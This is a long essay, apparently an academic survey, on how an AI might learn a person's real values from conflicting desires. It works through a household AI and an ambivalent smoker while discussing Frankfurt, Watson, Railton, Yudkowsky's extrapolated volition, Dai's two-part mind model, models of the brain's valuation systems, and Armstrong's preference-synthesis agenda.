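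### Why a higher-order desire would speak for the person

In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) raised the most influential objection to Frankfurt's account, which is that second-order volitions are themselves simply desires. Adding one to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them special standing. Someone could be a wanton about their second-order volitions, not caring which of them won. If a third-order desire is needed to settle that, the same question arises about it, and so on without end.

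Frankfurt anticipated the regress and answered that a person can stop it by identifying decisively with one desire. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to work has in effect decided that no higher-order question remains. Watson called this arbitrary because it rules out going to higher orders without explaining why the person may stop there.

According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later admitted that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He replaced it with the idea of a decision made without reservation, which he compared to checking a sum. Someone who has checked the figures and sees no reason to doubt them can stop without being arbitrary, even though they could always check again. Later still, he appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person has no inclination to change how things stand. Peeters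 thinks that both revisions halt the regress. But they rely on the absence of remaining doubt, and many smokers have much doubt. An AI following the revised account would have clear instructions only from people who had already made up their minds.

Watson replaces the hierarchy with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it, which means judging it good or worth pursuing. He argues that when people deliberate, they usually ask which action is most worthwhile, not which desire they want to be moved by. The smoker first judges that staying healthy is worth more than tonight's cigarette, and therefore wants to be moved by that judgement rather than by the craving.

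Watson uses decision theory to describe two views of reason. On the view he associates with David Hume, reason takes whatever initial values it is given and calculates which action has the highest expected value. On the view he associates with Plato, reason also sets the initial values. A maximiser resembles reason on Hume's view because it can work with any utility function, so someone else has to set its initial values.

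The distinction also affects how the AI treats a losing desire. Watson describes a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player gives the injury no value at all, not even a small positive value that other considerations outweigh. By contrast, a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him may still think he is giving up something good. If the smoker's craving is like the squash player's urge, the AI should delete the craving's column of scores. If it is like the celibate man's sexual desire, the AI should keep the column but give it less influence than the wish for health.

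A desire left out of the utility function can still give the AI a reason to act. Watson accepts that a frustrated desire may cause suffering, which is a reason to get rid of it. A person can do that by satisfying the desire or by other means, such as a tranquilliser or a cold shower. An AI could therefore take the smoker's discomfort seriously and offer nicotine patches, without treating a cigarette as something the smoker values.

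People can value their appetites as well as the things that satisfy them. They may value good food only because they get hungry, and would think it a loss if tasteless capsules kept them fed and free of hunger. A smoker could likewise value both the cigarette after dinner and the craving for it. Some desires that sound like values are only habits of upbringing. Watson describes someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it after no longer seeing any reason to stay married. A smoker from a strict family might wish the craving away out of guilt alone, while judging that an occasional cigarette does too little harm to worry about. On Frankfurt's account that wish could be a volition, but on Watson's it would not be a value.

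It is hard to find out what someone values. Watson says that a person's values are the principles and aims that they would state, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life. He admits that it is something of a fiction to suppose that most people have worked out such a system. A strong desire can also briefly change a person's judgement, he notes, so that they call its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. This happens to many smokers at ten at night. Watson's definition favours the judgement they make at breakfast, but this requires a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, that calm judgements are the accurate ones.

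### Endorsing the wrong desire

People can calmly endorse desires they would be better off without, or disown their best ones. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is weak and wicked. An AI that served only the desires Huck endorsed would have helped him turn Jim in. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit for helping Jim, because he is responding to Jim's humanity even though he doesn't see it in those terms.

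Watson's remarks about upbringing help only a little here. They would let the AI set aside Huck's scruple if he no longer believed in it and merely felt its pull. But Huck still believes in it, and he regards his sympathy for Jim as the lapse.

People can also be deliberately conditioned to endorse their desires. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth to like their place in society, might have the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. They want what they want to want, so they pass Frankfurt's test. Watson adds in a footnote that the same point applies to his own theory. The problem is the same as with Sen's resigned poor, except that it now affects second-order desires. Moving from choices to endorsements helps when people's choices fail to match their ideals, but it doesn't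 solve this problem, because the ideals themselves have adapted to a bad situation.

The best reply is to ask what people would endorse if they understood their situation better. Huck might approve of his sympathy if he saw clearly what slavery does to Jim and how he came to think of it as normal. The citizens of Huxley's world might reject their conditioning if they knew about it and had lived another way. But this reply relies on a prediction of what a person would approve, which lacks the simple authority of what they actually approve.

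### What an informed self would want

Several philosophers have developed that idea into a theory of value. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis defined a value as anything that people would tend to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, much as Frankfurt might, and took the ideal conditions to be those in which people imagine the thing as fully as possible. A smoker in those conditions would vividly imagine both the cigarette and breathing freely at seventy, so Lewis's test does not automatically favour health.

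Peter Railton held in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want in their actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. It doesn't matter whether the fully informed Lonnie is thirsty himself, because he is advising the actual Lonnie.

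Michael Smith also defended a theory of this kind. Smith (1989) set out to explain what makes actions right, while Lewis set out to explain value in general, and Smith thought that a theory of right action could be derived from a theory of value. He later made the point about advice clearer with a variation on Watson's squash player. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake the winner's hand, but the actual player would probably hit the winner if he went that close. The rational version would therefore advise the actual one to leave the court rather than shake hands.

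The same distinction changes what the household AI does. A perfectly rational version of the smoker, with no craving, could keep a packet in the cupboard for guests. An AI that copied this ideal version would stock cigarettes and cause the actual smoker to relapse. If the AI instead asked what the ideal version would want for the actual smoker, it would remove the cigarettes, or lock them away if it expected the smoker to go out and buy more on finding none.

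### Extrapolated volition for one person

Yudkowsky (2004) designed a version of this test for an AI to carry out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed that a powerful AI should work from what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The full proposal combines the results for all of humankind, but it starts with individuals. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes it contains one, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is for box B, and that giving him box A would not really help him.

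Yudkowsky treats mistakes about what kind of person to be in a similar way. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. An AI that inspects Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the justification afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. The AI predicts that, with less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it and offers reasons for it. The procedure also includes a test of endorsement, in which the AI asks whether Fred would want a given desire to count towards his volition before working out what that volition recommends.

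Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is only a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana after getting one but would complain indignantly if they didn't get one. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would accept at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. If the distance is long, the person would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

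A smoker could easily be muddled in this sense, resenting the AI in the morning if it buys cigarettes and at night if it doesn't. The AI would predict what the smoker would want if they knew more and had more of the character they hope for. If nearly all the predicted versions wanted the cigarettes gone, spread would be low and the AI could remove them. If about half did, spread would be high. Yudkowsky's rule is that when spread and muddle are high, an AI in its early stages should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. That is prudent for a machine that could reshape the world, but it doesn't help a household AI, because doing nothing is also a choice.

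He also suggests that distance should weaken instructions to do something much faster than it weakens warnings. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's far-off future selves would prize cheesecake for some unfathomable reason, an AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He sets a stricter limit for people helping a friend. They should stop once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere. He does not extend this limit to a genie that can grant lethal wishes. A household AI seems closer to a person helping a friend, so it should probably remove the cigarettes only if the smoker would readily agree when asked. Yudkowsky described all these measures as provisional and said he might scrap the whole proposal within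 a year.

### Ideal selves who disagree

An ideal adviser can settle a conflict only if there is one set of ideal advice. In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that there may not be. To compare a life with cigarettes and a life without them, an adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. The smoke-free life may come as a relief if the adviser lives it second, but if the smoking life comes second, the adviser may judge both while still craving cigarettes. One could wipe the adviser's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end, but the many ways of doing this could leave different impressions. Some experiences may also be impossible to combine, since someone who remembers years as a smoker can't know first-hand the contentment of a person who has never thought about smoking.

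Yudkowsky runs into a similar difficulty with Fred, an imagined hunter-gatherer from a remote people. Fred would need years of education before he could write the code for a safe AI. Different possible future Freds would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of these future selves. Extrapolating Fred's wish to be a better person could increase or reduce the disagreement among them, depending on how settled his idea of a better person is.

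A natural reply is to act only on advice that the person would give after all, or nearly all, of the possible orders of experience. Most informed versions of the unwilling smoker would presumably agree that lung cancer is worse than a few weeks of irritability. Where the versions disagree, the defender can say that the person's good is unsettled and that an accurate theory should reflect this. That seems right, but it means giving up the hope that idealisation will always produce a complete utility function. The AI's answer would also depend on which versions of the smoker its designers include and how they weigh them.

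Rosati also objects, according to Murphy (1999), that acquiring all the necessary information would change a person so much that their desires would no longer have authority over the person as they are now. This objection would apply even if every ideal self agreed. Murphy compares it to the doubt that agreements made by imaginary people in a thought experiment can bind real people, and considers neither objection decisive. Railton's distinction between advising a person and replacing them partly answers Rosati's objection, since a good doctor's advice can apply to a patient whose life is nothing like the doctor's, although the patient can refuse it. Yudkowsky's measure of distance answers more of the objection by giving less weight to selves the person can't understand. However, the people who most need correcting, such as the citizens of Huxley's world, may also be the furthest from understanding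 the correction.

### When the reflective part judges its own case

In all these theories, the reflective part of a person judges the rest. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, invented a simple two-part agent to test whether that is fair. The unconscious part, which Dai calls the master, wants health, sex, status and power. The conscious part, the slave, controls everything the agent does and says. It seeks pleasure, avoids pain, and pursues whatever other goals the master has given it.

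The unconscious part can't act directly. It rewards and punishes the conscious part with pleasure and pain, and it can change the conscious part's goals. For example, it might instil a passion for number theory because a brilliant mathematician gains status. If the agent's prospects of gaining status change, the agent may suddenly decide that mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy, without knowing why. The agent is sincere when it claims to love mathematics for its own sake, because the conscious part does the speaking and doesn't know about the unconscious part. The agent can also sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons and lose interest in altruism once it has the power.

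Dai then asks whose preferences an AI should extract, and considers three options.

If we consider the agent as a whole, the unconscious part's goals look like the real ones, and the love of mathematics looks like a means to them. A mind contains many subroutines with goals, and nobody counts their goals among the mind's true preferences.

One option is to count only the conscious part's desires, perhaps because only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part also runs things from day to day and might even take over, for instance by switching on an altruistic AI before the unconscious part could delete the conscious part's altruism. But the conscious part's goals keep changing, so the AI would extract different preferences on different dates, and this element of chance seems wrong to Dai.

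Dai attributed the option of a compromise between the two to the economist Robin Hanson, whose writings had inspired much of the model, and said he didn't understand the rationale for it.

In a smoker built like this agent, the unconscious part has health among its goals, so taking the agent as a whole could favour removing the cigarettes, unless smoking brought status. The conscious part seeks pleasure and might want the cigarettes, or it might sincerely wish to quit, but only for as long as that wish is useful. A compromise might favour the locked box, but it would need a rule for trading one part's goals against the other's.

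One reply, apparently by Hanson, suggested that the two parts would conflict less if the conscious part's values were closer to the unconscious part's, and so needed less frequent adjustment. The drawback is that hypocrisy can be useful, because people are more willing to associate with someone who sincerely professes noble aims. Dai accepted this for ordinary life, but asked whether the conscious part would have any duty to respect the other part's preferences if it could take over completely by building a powerful AI with values of its choosing. The reply was that human minds are not built for either part to work without the other, and that it is hard to have reliable opinions about a complete redesign. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves Dai's question open. An AI that counts only endorsed desires would carry out something like the takeover he describes.

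In *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2010) extended the model to cover akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. He reversed one of Dai's assumptions by giving the unconscious part control of action. The conscious part then works like a public relations agency that sincerely professes admirable goals, so nobody catches it lying. If the agent never acted on those goals, other people would notice, and eventually the conscious part would too, so the unconscious part allows just enough good behaviour to keep everyone convinced. Alexander recalls once crossing the street to avoid a beggar, which spared him both the expense of giving and the discomfort of refusing.

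On this account, a smoker might announce a plan to quit and buy patches, but keep a hidden packet of cigarettes. An AI that believed the announcement would throw the packet away. Alexander, who estimates that saving a child's life costs 900 dollars, also notes that someone may sincerely believe that saving a child matters more than a plasma television, and still buy the television. An AI that served only endorsed desires would donate the money abroad instead. Its owner might be grateful, or might realize that they never meant to take the principle that far.

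Alexander named hyperbolic discounting as a separate cause of akrasia, or failure of will, and disagreed with Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan, who had said that a similar model explains all of it. He also admitted that he couldn't predict when the conscious part will openly criticise the unconscious one, as when a nervous flyer says that the fear is silly. Commenters objected that the theory was needlessly elaborate, and that consciousness filters information for many purposes unrelated to reputation. A critic of Dai's model complained that it merely replaced one little person in the head with two. These are fair objections to the model as psychology, and neither author offered a direct test of it.

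The models create a problem for endorsement even if they are inaccurate, as long as they describe a possible mind. Asking Dai's agent which desires it endorses means asking the conscious part whether the conscious part should win. Asking again at a higher order doesn't help, because the same part answers. The conscious part also judges by values that the unconscious part chose, so its approval isn't independent evidence. An ideal-adviser theory would require revealing the whole arrangement to the conscious part, but it would still hold those values, so its informed verdict could still vary with when the AI asked.

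Defenders of endorsement can reply that every standard has some origin. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that people fall in love largely by chance and generally stand by the attachment anyway. The same commenter argued that people are the conscious part, so whatever they decide to build into an AI already expresses their preferences, including any concern for the other part. Watson's theory supports a version of this. He holds that a person can criticise some of their values only from the standpoint of others, and that someone who gave up every standpoint would no longer be an agent. That justifies the smoker in trusting their own judgement when nothing else is available. It is a weaker reason for an outside helper to ignore the craving, because the helper can consider both sides without having to let one of them decide.

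## The view that one of the brain's valuation systems holds a person's real values

If people can't judge their own desires fairly, neuroscience might show which ones are real. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group, suggested this in 2012. He drew on a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which describes at least three brain systems that each value a person's options and influence the choice. Their valuations can conflict, which would help explain why people break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Muehlhauser suggested that one of the three, the system that plans, might have a consistent utility function, hidden because the other two also affect behaviour. If people would reject the other two systems' valuations on reflection, an AI could recover the hidden function and maximise it.

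He put this forward tentatively, saying that nobody yet knew how the three systems interact or whether the planning system uses anything like a coherent utility function. But the proposal would greatly simplify the household AI's job. Reflection would be needed only once, to decide which system to trust. After that, the AI could work out what the smoker wants without asking whether the smoker approves of each desire.

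### How each system values an option

The model-based system plans by combining beliefs about what each action leads to with a reward function, which specifies how desirable each result is. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) gives the example of a person in a kitchen who believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with a probability of 0.9, where the chocolate has a value of 10. Opening the fridge is therefore worth 9, although the fridge itself is worth nothing. The same method works for longer chains of actions, but the number of possible chains soon becomes too large to search, as it does in chess.

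The model-free system stores one number for each action and adjusts it with experience. A common rule for the adjustment is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If a rat presses a lever, gets cheese worth 10 each time and has a learning rate of 0.5, the value of pressing rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons closely resemble the difference in brackets, which is one reason why neuroscientists take this kind of learning seriously.

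Suppose an experimenter poisons the cheese. The rat's planning system can infer that the lever leads to cheese and that the cheese is now bad, so pressing immediately loses its value in that system. The model-free value is still 8.75, because it is a record of past rewards and contains no information about cheese. If the model-free system alone controlled its behavior, the rat would keep pressing until enough bad experiences had lowered that value.

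The Pavlovian system produces approach and withdrawal. An animal can learn that a bell predicts food, but evolution has largely fixed what it then does, such as salivating and moving towards the food. Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe these responses as powerful but inflexible. In a 1986 experiment, the psychologist Wayne Hershberger made food recede when an animal approached it and come within reach when the animal retreated. The animals could not help approaching, even though they lost the food by doing so.

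All three systems could be at work in the smoker. The planning system could link tonight's cigarette to being in hospital in thirty years. The model-free system would assign a high value to smoking after dinner because relief has followed it thousands of times, and the Pavlovian system would make the smoker reach for an open packet. Muehlhauser regarded the last two as "dumb systems" that evolved because planning every action would take too much computation.

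### What the experiments found

Psychologists test for planning by changing the value of a reward after training. In one design that O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli describe in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, animals learn to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then pair one of the foods with illness. An animal that plans should do less of the action that produced that food. Some animals do, and so do some people in similar studies. After very long training, however, rats keep working for food they no longer want. Experimenters also found that people trained for longer were less sensitive to a change in the reward's value.

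Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) measured both kinds of control in the same people in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. Seventeen adults each completed 201 trials. On each trial they chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its usual screen 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other symbol's screen. That screen offered two more options, each paying money with a probability that drifted between 25 and 75 per cent.

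Trials in which a symbol leads to its less likely screen and the player still wins help show whether the player is planning or repeating rewarded choices. Suppose symbol A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen otherwise, while symbol B has the opposite odds. The player thinks the better option wins 60 per cent of the time on the pink screen and 40 per cent on the blue. Choosing A is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54, and choosing B is worth 0.46. The player picks A, lands on the blue screen by chance and wins, which raises their estimate for that screen to 70 per cent. A is now worth 0.63 and B is worth 0.67, so a player who plans will switch to B, while one who repeats rewarded choices will pick A again.

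The participants' choices reflected both model-free and model-based values. In the best-fitting model, which added the two together, the median weights were 61 per cent for model-free values and 39 per cent for model-based ones. These figures shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much people plan in general. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* that this task lacks the trade-off between accuracy and effort that researchers had assumed, so people may have had little reason to plan harder.

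Daw and his team also scanned people's brains. They found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both kinds of value. People whose choices showed more planning also tended to show more signs of planning in that region. One explanation they suggest is that the planning system helps to train the habits. If so, an AI that discarded a person's habits would also discard some of that person's earlier planning.

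Neither experiment shows that the systems have different values. The players in the two-step task wanted money, and the two systems differed only over how to get it. The overtrained rats were acting on outdated information about food. In cases like these Muehlhauser's suggestion is reasonable, because the habit is a poor way of getting something the animal or person wants anyway. The smoker is a harder case, because the craving and the wish for health are desires for different things.

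### From planning to having values

A smoker who runs out of cigarettes at ten at night may check which petrol station is still open and work out whether there is time to get back before a film starts. This is model-based control, and the craving supplies the goal. An AI that served only the planning system and ignored the smoker's habits and reflexes could still end up buying cigarettes. Planning finds the means to whatever the reward function ranks highly, much as reason does on the view that Watson attributes to Hume. A system's ability to plan well is therefore no evidence that its goals are the person's real values.

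Planning isn't always reflective either. Earlier studies had found that people plan less well when they do a second mental task at the same time, which suggested that planning requires slow deliberation. But Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, found that the second task did not impair planning if people had already practised the planning task. An experienced smoker might therefore plan the trip to the petrol station with little thought, so planning how to satisfy a desire does not by itself mean the person approves of it.

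A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave an evolutionary reason to doubt this view. Natural selection acted on what the systems did together, so the values in any one of them could be badly wrong if the others made up for it. For example, if parents have always got up automatically when a baby cries, there would have been little selection pressure for the planning system to value the baby's comfort above a night's sleep. An AI that served only the planning system might then soundproof the nursery so that the parents could sleep.

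Yudkowsky had a similar worry. Muehlhauser's first draft quoted him as saying that the theory would feel like an enormous gift basket left at his front door, and Yudkowsky objected that this left out his suspicion. He said that keeping only the consistent part would make his own proposal much easier, but then someone would jump up and announce, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" Another commenter found this uncomfortably personal. He said that his thinking was often close to sociopathic, and that empathy and ethical inhibitions made him take even abstract moral questions to heart. Huck Finn was in much the same position when he planned to turn Jim in but sympathy stopped him.

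Some evidence suggests that the roots of friendship are built in. Rigoli cites research in which very young children, in every culture studied, spontaneously helped adults and sought to bond with them. This evidence makes it risky to assume that whatever evolution hard-wired is a crude approximation to something better. It does not show that love belongs to the Pavlovian system, because people can also plan to obtain a built-in reward.

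### Wanting something without enjoying it

One reader of Muehlhauser's post worried that the proposal deals with what people want and leaves out what they like. The reader thought that at least some people probably get much of their fun from instinctive actions they never planned. If so, an AI that followed their plans could build a world they want now but wouldn't enjoy once they had it.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have long argued that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. In the 1990s they studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the regions that normally drive reward-seeking. The rats would not eat unless someone fed them, but they still made the usual facial expressions of pleasure when sugar water touched their tongues. Addiction can produce the opposite pattern. Berridge and Robinson propose that repeated use of a drug makes the brain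 more sensitive to it, so a person with an advanced addiction may want the drug intensely but get little pleasure from it.

Rigoli notes that a reward function describes wanting, since it is meant to explain decisions. The AI therefore could not learn what the smoker enjoys by recovering the planning system's reward function. If that function assigned cigarettes a high value, the AI would keep buying them even if they gave the smoker hardly any pleasure.

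One could answer that most people want to enjoy their future, so they already plan for enjoyment, but this helps only if they predict well what they will enjoy. In a 1992 study by the neuroscientist Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and some of them were then allowed to eat until they were full. As long as the lever produced nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones, because they had never eaten this food on a full stomach and still valued it as they had when hungry. Once the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped after a few tries. Poor information about what an outcome is worth can cause errors in planning as well as in habits.

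A reply to this reader suggested that, on reflection, people would want minds that take pleasure in getting what they want. That might well be an improvement, but it changes the proposal, because the AI would now be altering what people enjoy as well as finding out what they value.

### Whether the brain divides so neatly

The proposal also works only if an AI can separate the planning system from the rest of the brain. Collins and Cockburn (2020) argue in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* that the division between planning and model-free learning has been useful but is too simple. A model-free learner with a good working memory can adapt quickly and appear to be planning, while a planner with an outdated map or goal can appear to be acting out of habit. So when the smoker lights up despite wanting to quit, an observer can't be sure whether the cause was habit or a planning error.

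Collins and Cockburn also point out that both kinds of learning are made of smaller processes, some of which they may share. For instance, both need to turn the taste of an apple into a number. If a single process does this for both, it is a better candidate than planning for the place where values enter, and it belongs to neither system in particular. The boundary with Pavlovian responses is also blurred. O'Doherty and colleagues cite a review by Dayan and Berridge (2014), *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, for evidence that some of these responses change as soon as the outcome's value does, before the animal experiences the outcome again.

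According to Collins and Cockburn, people who do well on tests of goal-directed behaviour tend to show more model-based control, as the theory predicts, but researchers have struggled to link habits to model-free learning. It is also surprisingly hard to give people strong habits in a laboratory. One rival account of habit is that repeating an action strengthens it directly, whether or not a reward follows. A habit formed this way involves no valuation, so leaving it out of the utility function would lose nothing.

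Amir Dezfouli and Balleine proposed another alternative in 2012, that habits are sequences of actions that a person chooses as a unit and then runs through without checking. If so, the smoker's planning system might select the whole routine of picking up the packet and lighter and going out to the balcony. The routine would look automatic but still serve one of the smoker's goals. Whether an AI should ignore the habit would then depend on that goal rather than on its being a habit.

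### Where the goals come from

The theory of model-based control explains how someone pursues a goal once they have it. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield note that an engineer who trains a machine writes its reward function, but no one does this for an animal in the wild. They suggest that people have desired levels, or setpoints, for things like hydration, money and social standing, and that an outcome is valuable to the extent that it brings them closer to those levels.

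Suppose someone is two units short of water and one unit short of food. If we measure the total shortfall as a straight-line distance, it is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. A unit of water cuts it to about 1.41, so the water is worth about 0.82. A unit of food cuts it only to 2, so the food is worth about 0.24. If the person were two units short of food and one of water, these values would be reversed. A utility function can allow for this if its outcomes include the state of the person's body, but an AI that treated the values at one moment as permanent would be wrong once the person's needs changed.

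Juechems and Summerfield mention drug addiction as a case in which one goal may dominate all the others. The craving would then be one of the goals that the smoker's plans serve. They assume that the setpoints for food and water are innate, but say they don't know how people acquire goals such as becoming a lawyer. They suspect that the process is partly arbitrary and that friends and advertising influence it. A person who started smoking because of an advertisement may have acquired the goal this way.

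Rigoli looks more closely at how new goals form, and this work is the most damaging to Muehlhauser's proposal. In the crucial experiment, which John Parkinson and colleagues published in 2005, rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar. If the rats had cared about the cue only as a sign of sugar, they should have ignored the lever, but they pressed it because they had come to want the cue for its own sake.

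In Rigoli's interpretation, the cue gained a stored value through model-free learning, and this value then entered the reward function the rats used to make decisions. Something similar may explain why people want money even when they have nothing to spend it on. Wanting money for its own sake could also save a lot of computation, because aiming for money is usually simpler than working out everything it might buy. Rigoli adds that model-based learning can't supply such goals, almost by definition, because it learns what leads to what, while the reward function specifies what is worth having.

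If this is right, an AI can't avoid the model-free system's influence by serving only the planning system, because some of the planning system's goals came from model-free learning. The smoker may have come to value the cigarette itself, or the ten minutes on the balcony, through years of association with relief. This also partly answers Yudkowsky's worry. Love for a friend may have begun with built-in responses to warmth and company and since become a goal that the person plans for. An AI that served the planning system would then preserve that love, but could still miss any part of it that never became a goal.

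The evidence for this is stronger in rats than in people. In one study, children worked for a cue after watching other children receive it along with a reward, but nobody checked whether they would still want the cue if the reward lost its appeal. Rigoli also proposes that people can adopt a goal by seeing someone else pursue it. In a 1961 experiment, children who had watched someone attack a doll later attacked it themselves, although the attacker had received no reward. They may have adopted the attacker's goal, or they may have copied the movements. Studies of adults who read about someone trying to make money don't establish whether people adopt goals this way, since in one of them the story affected only people already interested in money. It is even less clear how someone comes to value an abstraction such as respect for tradition, and Rigoli calls his own suggestion speculative.

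### What an AI could still use

Muehlhauser was right that some behaviour is poor evidence of what a person values, and the devaluation test is one way to identify it. Suppose the smoker starts using a patch that removes the relief a cigarette used to bring, and knows this. They still light up on the balcony after dinner, but wouldn't cross the road to buy a packet. The household AI could reasonably give those cigarettes little weight. Treating them as mistakes is a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but a mild one, because the AI overrules an action only when the person no longer wants the result. The AI also wouldn't need to know whether the cause was a model-free habit, simple repetition or a failed plan. A powerful AI doesn't need to copy the brain's shortcuts, since it can do more of the planning itself.

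The test gives a different result for a smoker who walks a mile in the rain for a cigarette and sincerely wishes they didn't want it. This smoker's planning system serves the craving on some evenings and the wish for health on others, so its reward function includes both desires. An AI that chooses that system over the other two still faces the same conflict and needs to know how much each desire should count.

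## The view that every desire counts and must be weighed

An AI that finds both the craving and the wish for health among a smoker's goals could give each some weight instead of looking for the real one. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a procedure for this in a 2019 research agenda. It uses as many of the person's desires as the AI can find, including those the person disapproves of, which get less weight but are not necessarily dropped. In an earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong had described the task as extracting one consistent reward function from inconsistent data about one person's values. He thought conflicts between people were the easier case.

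Armstrong estimated that the plan had a 10 per cent chance, or slightly more, of working as a route to safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas useful to other approaches. He told the Future of Life Institute in a 2019 podcast that he was aiming for an adequate result, because people's preferences are too contradictory for an ideal one.

### Finding desires in mental models

The procedure starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in a mental model between situations that differ in only one respect. The smoker might picture tonight with and without a cigarette, and prefer to have the cigarette. They might also picture themselves at seventy with healthy or damaged lungs, and prefer the healthy lungs. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first model leaves out future health and the second leaves out tonight's cigarette. They conflict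 only when the AI has to decide what to put in the cupboard.

Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because he and Mindermann had shown that behaviour is compatible with any goal. He accepts that treating these models as where preferences are found is itself a normative assumption.

The AI also has to work out what each model is about. Armstrong suggests testing this by prediction. If researchers think a brain pattern stands for hunger, but it appears only when the person is having sex, they have labelled it wrongly. Armstrong also had to revise his definition of a partial preference because, according to *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, the original could not express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is".

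At any moment, a person has only a few of these models in mind. To find the others, the AI would ask what Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions about an imagined situation. For example, it might ask the smoker whether coming home tonight to an empty cupboard would be a relief or an annoyance. The questions have to be short because a long story could create a preference that wasn't there before.

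The answer to a short question can depend on several preferences. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of ten firefighters at Notre-Dame who could save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them die. Someone deciding whether they should go in has to combine preferences, perhaps about lives, history and religion. "Should there be cigarettes in the house?" is also a composite question. The AI would learn more by asking separately how much the person cares about enjoying the evening and about protecting their lungs.

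Each partial preference has a weight that measures how strongly the person feels about it. Armstrong would reduce the weight of preferences about extreme situations, because familiar concepts may not apply there and people often imagine a lasting satisfaction that they wouldn't feel.

### Combining the pieces

A preference about one evening covers little beyond that evening, so the AI has to generalise. Armstrong's example is wanting to see a film today with a particular friend. The AI would combine this with the person's other preferences about films and company, and might eventually have to decide whether a friend in virtual reality counts as company. He first suggested that standard machine learning could handle this generalisation. One reader asked how it could extend a preference for happy experiences to physical systems unlike any brain, when nobody knows which systems have experiences.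 Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do that, though he saw it as a problem of connecting concepts to the world.

The AI also has to group similar preferences, or it will count some of them more than once. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who compares two flats and gives one of them points for its good location, its short commute and the later mornings it allows. The short commute and later mornings are benefits of the location, so the flat gets credit for its location three times. A smoker might mention both health and being able to run for a bus. If the AI scored these identically and gave each the same weight as the craving, the craving would have a third of the total weight instead of half.

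The remaining steps are to normalise the desires, or put them on one scale, and then add them up according to their weights. Normalisation is necessary because the numbers in a utility function have no fixed unit. Armstrong said in the podcast that he had failed to find a method with all the formal properties one would want. At the time he was using a method that scores the best possible outcome as 1 and the average outcome as 0.

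Armstrong's two main reasons for wanting a utility function at all are stability and portability. If a person has circular preferences, what they end up with depends on the order of the offers they receive. Armstrong expects people to become more consistent as they gain control over their own minds, so he would rather build a consistent function deliberately than have one arise by chance. A utility function is also easier to move from one agent or situation to another than other kinds of goal are.

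The argument from stability is persuasive about loops but less so about change in general. A commenter on Armstrong's post *A theory of human values* worried that his approach would lock in people's values before philosophers had worked out how to improve them. Armstrong listed moral growth as something his method only partly captured.

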